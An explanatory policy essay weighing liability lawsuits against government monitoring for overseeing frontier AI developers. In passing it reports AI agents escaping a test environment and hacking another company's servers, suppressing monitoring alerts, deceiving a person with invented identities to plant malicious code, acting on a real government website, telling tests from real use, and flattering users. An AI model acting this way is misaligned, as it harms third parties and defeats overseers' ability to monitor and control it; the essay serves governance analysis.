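# Reactive enforcement or proactive monitoring in the oversight of frontier AI

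## The two approaches to overseeing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, answering scientific questions and operating other software. Governments have two basic ways to oversee the companies that build these models, called frontier developers. In reactive enforcement, they act after an incident or a violation, through investigation, penalties, lawsuits or emergency orders. In proactive monitoring, they continuously collect and analyse information about developers, without any suspicion that anyone has broken a rule, so that they can act before harm occurs. A third arrangement, supervision, comes from banking. Officials have an ongoing relationship with each company, with wide rights to information and wide discretion over what to demand.

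### What counts as frontier AI, and who builds it

Definitions of frontier AI differ. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier models as those with the most training compute to date. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and GPT-4, from 2023, took ten thousand times as much. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

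Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define the frontier by capability and set no compute threshold. Their definition also covers agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, and robots that run on frontier models. US Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, also uses capability, defining a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

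Governments care about a model's capabilities, but nobody can measure them before the model exists. Belfield argues for counting compute because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it.

Few companies can afford such runs. Belfield estimated that international oversight would need to cover five to ten companies, and expected government testing to begin in earnest with models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Many steps in the AI supply chain also have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the law can therefore reach frontier development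 without a massive near-term increase in state capacity.

### What the developer knows and the government does not

Identifying the companies is easier than learning how they use their models internally. When a company releases a model, outsiders immediately start producing information about it through user complaints, research and news coverage. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this doesn't happen with internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company, often before or without releasing it publicly. The internal versions may also be riskier. Developers often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research, and they may let a model read private code or start training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code.

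Even with a copy of the model, anyone seeking proof would still be at a disadvantage. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of developers' advantage, including the training data, records of design decisions, logs of how a system behaved in use, and the computing power to analyse this material. For internal models, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

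Kwon and Casper describe the difficulty as circular, because officials need information to oversee developers, but only oversight could compel developers to provide it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let officials request code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but officials would already have to know which company to investigate. In the worst case, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without government officials knowing it existed.

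The developer's advantage has limits, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A government with full access to a company's files would not learn about capabilities the company itself had missed.

### A grid of instruments

Governments' oversight tools differ in whether they collect information before or after harm, and in whether they use it to prove that someone broke a rule or to warn of something that may happen. Pure reactive enforcement collects information after harm to prove a violation, while proactive monitoring collects it before harm to give warning. Other tools collect information before harm to prove a violation, or after harm to warn of what may happen next.

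| | To prove a violation | To give warning |
|---|---|---|
| After harm | Lawsuits; fines for harmful breaches | Incident reports |
| Before harm | Fines for missing reports; pre-release tests with a legal pass mark; resident examiners | Compute reports; near-miss reports; pre-release tests without a pass mark; resident examiners |

A lawsuit is the clearest example of reactive enforcement, because someone suffers harm and then gathers evidence of who was at fault. Fines are a less clear example, since a company can owe one for skipping a required report even if nobody has been harmed.

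Incident reports describe past events and are meant to help prevent future ones. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. Some laws, including California's SB 53, require such reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how SB 53 is being implemented. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

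Governments can learn from compute reports about large training runs and the data centres that could host them, but not whether anyone has broken the rules. Belfield argues in their favour that a threshold triggers scrutiny in advance, whereas a purely reactive government would wait for risks to appear in use. Bengio and colleagues use the wider term "ecosystem monitoring", which also covers where models and data come from and how people use them.

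Which approach a pre-release test belongs to depends on what officials can do with the result. Many of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. The result is a warning if it only informs officials, but it becomes evidence of compliance if they can refuse release. In late 2026, the United States was moving towards giving officials that power. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December there were three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

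Resident examiners serve both purposes, because the same observation can lead to a penalty case or a warning. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear regulators already keep inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some AI regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The private counterpart is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer.

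Qiao and colleagues recommend prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, sustained monitoring for effects that build up slowly, and tests before deployment for consequences that may be widespread and hard to reverse. The scheme is sensible, but it requires knowing in advance which kind of harm is coming.

### Patrols, alarms and the timing of law

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew a similar distinction between two ways the US Congress oversees the agencies to which it delegates work. *The Bureaucracy*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, summarises both. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings, which takes considerable effort. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access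 to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, so that they can look for problems instead. McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators, who want credit and re-election, to prefer fire alarms because they require almost no effort from legislators and draw attention to what constituents care about. On their account, Congress was still holding agencies accountable this way when it appeared to be neglecting oversight.

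The argument depends heavily on who raises the alarm. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call these people sentinels and review research on how they go wrong. Some are biased, like students who complain about an unexpectedly low grade but not an unexpectedly high one. Others have such extreme preferences that they raise the alarm too often, and the overseer stops listening. When a developer deploys frontier AI internally, there may also be no sentinel except an employee willing to speak up.

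(The metaphor is a little unfair to actual police forces. *How the Public Became the Caller*, a history of American policing, traces how communications technology and central call centres gave private callers the power to decide what officers attend to. Much police work came to run on alarms.)

Lawyers and economists distinguish the two approaches by timing. Ex ante control, such as a safety standard or a permit, applies before an activity does harm, and ex post control, chiefly liability in court, applies afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors for choosing between them: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those at fault could pay for the full harm, whether they might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. The first factor tends to favour liability where companies know more than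 regulators, as they do with frontier AI. The second may favour regulation if the harm could exceed what a company owns.

The two approaches also interact. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) models a firm that chooses a level of precaution *x*. Precaution costs *C(x)*, and accidents have an expected cost of *A(x)*, which falls as precaution rises. The best level for society minimises *C(x) + A(x)*. But under a negligence rule, the firm pays for an accident only if a court later finds its precautions inadequate. If the firm cannot predict the court's standard, it attaches a probability *R(x)* to losing and minimises *C(x) + A(x)R(x)* instead.

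Two effects then work in opposite directions. Because *R(x)* is below one, the firm does not bear the whole cost of accidents, so it may take too little care. But more care also lowers its chance of losing in court, so it may take too much. The model alone does not determine which effect is larger. The paper's example of great uncertainty about the legal standard was genetic engineering, then a new technology, and frontier AI faces similar uncertainty today. The paper concludes that a safety standard can correct the errors of liability, and that where both apply, the standard should be set lower than would be right if it were used alone. American drug law already combines the two. Manufacturers must test a drug before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and they remain liable afterwards.

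These traditions draw slightly different distinctions. Patrols and alarms differ in who looks for problems, while ex ante and ex post control differ in when the law applies. An employee who reports a reckless experiment acts as a fire alarm, even though no harm has occurred yet. A safety standard is ex ante control even if no official ever visits. Neither tradition deals much with information that suggests trouble without proving it, which is what intelligence analysts ordinarily work with.

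### The steps of intelligence work

Intelligence-style monitoring uses the methods of intelligence agencies. Officials set questions, collect information from many sources, assess it under uncertainty and warn the people who can act. Accounts divide this process in different ways, but five steps cover it. An invented example shows what each step would mean for AI.

1. Requirements. A minister responsible for the electricity grid asks an analysis office whether any developer is likely, within six months, to have a model that can break into a grid operator's network without human help. The question has a danger and a deadline in it, so the analysts know what they can ignore.
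2. Collection. The office gathers compute reports, power records for new data centres, evaluation scores and interviews with security staff. It learns that one developer, call it Larkfield, has tripled the compute behind its latest training run and stopped publishing its hacking scores.
3. Analysis. Neither fact is conclusive. The larger run might be for a video model, and Larkfield may have dropped the hacking test because it had become too easy. The analysts compare these explanations with the worrying one, look for evidence that would separate them, and settle on a 60% chance, with low confidence.
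4. Warning. They send the minister one page with the estimate, the reasons for it, the main gaps, and the date after which action would come too late.
5. Decision. The minister chooses whether to seek an early test of the model, have grid operators bring forward their repairs, or wait. The result supplies the next question.

An enforcement lawyer with the same file would probably close it, because Larkfield has broken no rule and a 60% estimate held with low confidence is a poor basis for prosecution. The estimate may still be enough for the minister to justify repairs that the grid needed anyway.

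None of this requires a spy agency. Public-health authorities follow much the same steps when they test sewage for poliovirus. Frontier AI companies could file most of the raw material with a civilian body. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the US Commerce Department has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). A civilian body is not necessarily free from political influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

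### Where the approaches part

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. People who accept that both risks exist can still disagree on five points.

- Does a response after an incident come soon enough, or could the first serious harm already be too large to repair?
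- Do compute records and capability trends give warning that a government could use?
- Can overseers get the information that matters from companies that have reasons to keep it to themselves?
- Would the responsible institutions act on a warning if they had one?
- Can a government hold broad powers to watch developers without abusing them?

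## The case for enforcing the law after harm

Supporters of reactive enforcement usually begin by arguing that people know little about a technology before it is used. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made "permissionless innovation" the slogan of this view in a 2014 book of that name. He argued that the law should allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they appear. The precautionary principle, by contrast, requires inventors to show first that their inventions are safe. Thierer objects that a policy built around worst cases also prevents the best ones, and that people don't notice the loss of products that were never made.

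The record of prediction in AI gives some support to enforcing the law after harm. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on the largest models, and its drafters worried mainly about weapons, hacking and loss of human control. By 2026, states were suing over chatbots that allegedly flattered their users, fed their delusions and encouraged some of them to kill themselves. Officials who tested only for the dangers on the 2023 list would have missed these alleged harms. But the drafters were right to worry about hacking. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

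Early rules can also waste money even when officials have identified the right danger. Suppose a regulator requires every developer to build an isolated test centre that costs $50 million, but one developer could reduce risk just as much for $5 million by taking passwords and network access away from its test agents. The rule makes that developer waste $45 million. If the developer instead had to pay for any damage its agents did, it would choose the cheaper method, even if the regulator didn't know about it.

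Some opponents of advance controls also distrust the companies that ask for them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside tests and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He was using the term for regulated companies bending the rules in their own favour, typically by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. Liability does not create this barrier, because a newcomer pays nothing until it causes harm. But the charge has less force against rules that apply only to the largest developers, since a small company would not face them until it reached the frontier.

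### Koonin's doubts about prevention

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, also distrusts advance approval, but for different reasons. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he separates the use of AI from its development. He accepts that governments can regulate use, and already do, for instance in hiring or medical diagnosis. He doubts that any government can restrain development, and his reasons concern other countries more than domestic developers.

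Koonin thinks inspectors can't look for AI the way they look for nuclear weapons. A weapons programme needs enrichment plants and rare materials, but a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Countries also tend to keep agreements that require little sacrifice and abandon those that require a lot, as he says they did with greenhouse gases, and giving up AI would mean losing military power as well as money. Even a government that wanted to hold back would face opposition from oncologists, farmers and others who benefit from the technology. He concludes that rules that slow only Western developers would give the lead to less accountable countries. He would rather protect critical infrastructure against attack and keep American companies ahead.

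Koonin expects little from a mandatory safety test before release, because the risks are too broad, people can use a model in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast. He only partly agrees, though, with those who would wait for harm. He wants developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a designated government body. He also sees "genuine merit" in examiners like those in banking, who could require changes before a problem became a public crisis. But he rejects the power to stop a release, and any pretence that domestic oversight controls AI worldwide.

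His argument about detection is also weaker at the frontier. His example of an invisible project is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers, whereas Belfield expected only five to ten companies to need international oversight. His warning that a developer could escape a supervisor by moving abroad or publishing its model also applies to courts. A state can't easily collect damages from a company that has moved its assets overseas, and a judge can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

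### The 2026 state suits against OpenAI

Enforcing the law after harm requires laws that apply when the harm occurs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, believes they already exist. EPIC writes in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, spent much of 2026 testing that claim.

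Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot when it sued the company behind Character.AI. By May, some chatbot companies had begun changing their practices to prepare for investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these as separate suits by states that coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Texas sued later in October, and Oregon followed in November with a suit over child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to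 sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

Reactive enforcement suits this kind of harm. Injured people or their families know about the harm and often have the conversations. Outsiders can also study the product. Florida's lawyers cited a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no" (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). The states could use general consumer-protection statutes, so no legislator had to foresee chatbots. Large companies can also pay for harms on this scale. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, ending claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

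The suits may already have changed OpenAI's conduct, although the evidence is thin. The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the threat of litigation influenced that decision. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the allegations in the October suits may predate the teen version. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

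The same consumer-protection laws fit the Hugging Face hack less well, because they mainly concern what companies sell and what they tell buyers, and the agent was an experimental model in an internal test. MLex (2026) reported that some observers saw a mismatch for this reason. States still reacted quickly. Iowa's attorney general announced on 3 August that 15 states were asking OpenAI for answers (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. California sued on 16 November and relied on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers conduct endangering the public at large and does not require a customer.

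*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Bonta drew on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. He also complained that the full extent of the violations was unknown because OpenAI was not transparent. Using a developer's publications against it is in tension with wanting more transparency, because a developer that expects to be sued over its own reports has a reason to publish less.

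Suits like these can also lead to controls before harm occurs, one company at a time. Some of the October demands would restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Granting those demands would create something close to a licence for a single developer, with no accepted test for meeting its condition. Politics can also influence the choice of defendant. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that the Texas attorney general was running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI.

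### Shavell's comparison applied to AI

The four factors that the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1984 help explain why courts are better able to deal with the chatbot harms than with a catastrophe.

The strongest point in favour of liability is that developers know their own models better than regulators do. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats the regulator's ignorance as the main reason regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount. This advantage shrinks when the developer does not understand the risk either. A company cannot weigh the harm from an accident it has not imagined, and OpenAI did not plan for its agent to leave the test environment.

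The two kinds of harm differ most in whether the developer can pay for them. A large developer can compensate the families in the chatbot cases, but it could not pay for a long failure of the national electricity grid. Economists call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof", a problem that Shavell's later survey of accident law also covers. For such a company, a $500 billion disaster and a $5 trillion one are equally expensive, because either would bankrupt it.

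A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on whether victims can trace their losses to it. Attorneys general help when each person's loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. They help less when a criminal plans an attack using a model that nobody can identify, or when the harm takes many years to appear.

Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because courts spend money only when something has gone wrong, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. For AI, the saving is smaller than it looks because courts can duplicate each other's work. Bernard and Hendrix count 13 complaints against OpenAI in two days of October, and nine state courts were due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

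Shavell thought liability suited the activities that typically lead to private lawsuits, but that serious hazards to health or the environment needed direct regulation. In his model, either method can be better than the other when used alone, but using both is generally best.

### When a company will pay for a precaution

The second and third of these factors can be written as a condition for deterrence. Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *d* the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, *q* the chance that a court holds the company liable if the accident happens, and *P* the most that the company can pay, up to the full harm. A company that cares only about money takes the precaution if

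*c < d × q × P*.

Suppose a developer could cut the probability of a $500 billion accident from 1% to 0.8% by spending $200 million on better isolation for its most capable agents. The developer has $100 billion in assets and would have a 50% chance of being liable if the accident happened, whether or not it took the precaution.

The precaution is worth 0.002 × $500 billion, or $1 billion, to society, which is five times its cost. It is worth only 0.002 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $100 million, to the company, which is half its cost, so the company keeps its $200 million and accepts the risk. Doubt about whether a lawsuit would succeed halves the company's incentive, and the company's limited assets cut the rest by four-fifths.

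The real incentive could be stronger, because managers may take the precaution out of conscience or to protect the company's reputation. It could also be weaker, because $100 billion may overstate what victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value lies in expected future business, which a disaster would destroy.

### Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

Defenders of liability have proposed ways to fix these failures. One is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Another is compulsory insurance, which would make more money available to victims. The table applies both to the example, assuming that strict liability makes a successful claim certain and that an insurer lowers its premium by as much as its expected payout falls.

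| Rule | Chance of liability | Money available | Company's expected saving | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | $100 billion | $100 million | No |
| Strict liability | 100% | $100 billion | $200 million | Indifferent |
| Full insurance | 50% | $500 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Both | 100% | $500 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

Strict liability alone only makes the company indifferent to taking the precaution, even if victims always win. That assumption is generous, because they would have to prove that the company's model caused the harm. A negligence rule might work better if courts made clear that the precaution was required and that a company that took it would owe nothing. The company would then spend $200 million on the precaution to avoid an expected liability of 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million. But a court would have to announce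 the right precaution before the accident, which would make its job much like a safety regulator's.

Courts could use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to make a developer pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award them when an AI system does modest harm that could have been too large to insure. Suppose the same $200 million precaution also makes a small hacking incident 10 percentage points less likely, and the developer again has a 50% chance of being held liable if one occurs. An award of $18 billion after such an incident would add 0.1 × 0.5 × $18 billion, or $900 million, to the company's incentive to take the precaution. That makes up the whole shortfall in the original calculation, and the company can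 afford the award.

American courts would probably not allow such an award. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be more than a single-digit multiple of the victim's loss. If the small incident did $50 million of damage, $18 billion would be 360 times the loss. Even the $2 billion needed to make the company indifferent would be 40 times the loss. A near miss that harms nobody would normally give nobody grounds to sue. Legislators could set a statutory penalty for near misses instead, but officials would have to find out about them. The method also does nothing about a catastrophe with no smaller accident before it.

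Compulsory insurance does the most to fix the problem in this example. The law has to require it because a company with $100 billion has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Enough cover to bring the total available above $200 billion would change this company's decision, so the cover need not reach the full $500 billion. That is still a lot of insurance. American nuclear operators, which must by law carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, have about $16 billion between them for a single accident, and the law caps their liability at roughly that level.

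Insurance also works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the company saves nothing by being careful. An insurer would therefore want to see test results, security arrangements and internal incident reports, and to keep checking as the models changed, which would amount to monitoring the developer before any harm occurred. If it found something alarming, it could raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy, but it would have no duty to warn the government unless the law said otherwise.

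## The case for government monitoring before harm

Supporters of proactive monitoring want governments to look for dangerous models before those models cause harm, instead of waiting to learn about them from insurers or courts. These supporters disagree about how much information officials should see and who should act on it.

### Measuring AI as governments measure the economy

Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) pointed out that governments had nothing similar for AI. Officials mostly learned about it by calling experts together, which was too slow and irregular. The paper proposed permanent government programmes to measure AI, by collecting information that reduces uncertainty, and to monitor it, by repeating the measurements so that officials can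 see changes.

Government monitoring would include testing systems already in use. In 2018, the Gender Shades research project found that commercial facial recognition worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin type, and IBM changed its system in response. A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested more than a hundred such systems and also found large disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like these to run continuously, because companies keep updating their systems after an audit.

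Officials would also follow research by counting papers, tracking scores on standard tests, and estimating from publications how much computing power and money each advance had required. If work on AI for hacking suddenly increased, a government could put more money into defence. Because a language model's abilities depend partly on the computing power behind it, officials could also see which companies were likely to have highly capable models soon.

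Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should choose the questions and keep the core data, but could pay universities or companies to do some of the work. They wanted officials to build their own technical skills. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement schemes that served commercial interests. Governments could use monitoring for early warning, and also to check whether products obeyed the law, publish rankings for buyers, compare countries and decide which research to fund.

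Under the proposal, officials would generally see only what an ordinary customer could, although the paper allowed for some confidential sharing about security threats. This limit was reasonable when researchers routinely posted their work online, but a government with a customer's access could not have examined the experimental agent behind the Hugging Face hack. After that incident, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) called for companies to provide more information and for government to build more capacity to evaluate models.

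### Information now, rules later

A newer proposal gives governments access to confidential information but asks them to hold back on rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

- AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or which rules would suit it.
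- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

They conclude that governments should prepare to regulate but postpone most of the regulation. Developers would first publish information that is safe to share and send more sensitive material, such as test results and security arrangements, to a government office in confidence. Auditors would then check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. Employees could report a serious danger without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to deal with such risks.

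Governments would meanwhile hire experts, fund their own model tests and set up secure ways to share results. Winter and Bullock call the strategy "radical" because they would spend almost without limit on it. They would consider a measure worth the money even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They note that UK AISI gets about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they think even this is far too little. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) also calls for rebuilding the US government's expertise.

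Winter and Bullock accept much of Adam Thierer's criticism of early regulation, but not his conclusion that governments can mostly rely on existing law. They write that no sensible person would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and that transformative AI could be as important militarily. They also reject a strict precautionary principle, because AI might prevent catastrophes as well as cause them, and because authoritarian countries would probably continue developing it.

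Winter and Bullock object to anticipatory regulation, which means writing rules for a technology's expected future, because they think governments predict badly. Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected people to copy music on digital audio recorders, so it required those machines to block copies of copies and made their manufacturers pay royalties. But people soon copied music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover. By contrast, Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet turned out well.

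Two examples can't establish how often early regulation fails, but the Audio Act illustrates a common problem, in which a law covers one device and people switch to another. Reporting rules can fail in the same way. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A reporting law with SB 1047's cutoff would not have covered it.

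Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency update the definition. Collecting information still requires someone to predict which facts will matter. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, but that is less harmful than keeping a useful product off the market, which an unnecessary licence requirement can do.

### What reporting would cost developers

The US government proposed a reporting rule under President Biden and later abandoned it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, but their estimate leaves out the work of preparing each email.

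Suppose each quarterly report took 20 employees two weeks, at $10,000 per employee per week. Each report would cost $400,000, and a year of reports would cost $1.6 million. That is less than 2% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Even if the true figure were several times higher, a frontier developer could easily pay it. So the claim that reporting costs almost nothing is roughly right about money, as long as the report mostly describes tests the company would have run anyway.

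It is less convincing about legal and security risks. A report that describes a weakness could help someone sue the company, as OpenAI's publications helped California. A government office that holds several developers' security plans would also attract spies. Winter and Bullock note that companies didn't oppose the basic idea of the abandoned rule, but stressed that the government must handle their information securely.

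Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using these reports in court. Companies might then be more candid, but the courts would lose evidence they need to hold developers liable. Winter and Bullock want both better information and stronger liability but don't explain how to resolve this conflict.

### Easterly's weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, is more concerned with what happens to information after officials receive it. Her Oman Observer article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), compares recent AI incidents with the warnings before the September 11 attacks. In one incident, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and invented identities to trick a person into running it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't realise for several days that its agents were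 responsible.

Easterly proposes that the federal government convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the frontier developers would meet senior intelligence and security officials to discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence is, and what the government should do now if it is true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the main scenarios, the evidence for and against them, gaps in knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk.

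The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be responsible for deciding what to do. The official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or report the gravest risks to the president. Easterly modelled the council on CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which competing companies and the government shared information about threats. She says the collaborative lacked "cadence and consequence", which the council's weekly meetings and the responsible official would provide.

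The council's central question could distort its work, because a group that looks for the most dangerous plausible story every week will usually find one. An official who receives 50 alarming assessments a year may stop paying attention. Recording the evidence against each scenario would help, especially if the council also reviewed its earlier assessments. Easterly also says the council would need no new statute. A White House official can direct government agencies without one, but Easterly doesn't explain what would require a company to hand over an unreleased model.

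The US government soon did something similar to part of this plan. In October 2026, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its first cases involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

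Emil Michael, a Pentagon official on the task force, is designing a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other problems early, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. These are steps towards regular collection, but a study and a 120-day deadline are different from a weekly assessment that somebody must act on. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from the effort, even though Easterly's model came from there.

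### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Easterly, Winter and Bullock assume that a government that learns of a danger will still be able to act on it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, questions this assumption in *The Closing Window*. He asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all agreed that they should.

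Barnett starts from the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find if they sit in a few large data centres. Running the finished model may take only a few chips. The weights of a leading open model fit in about a terabyte of storage, so people can copy them easily, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is therefore much easier than containing the model afterwards.

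Even control over training could weaken with time. The paper cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need only 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or in less than 14 months at the fastest. If a government waited to start monitoring, dangerous training runs might by then be too small to notice.

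Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection. Six would be difficult to undo, such as the spread of chips to places where governments can't track them. The remaining five, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to undo.

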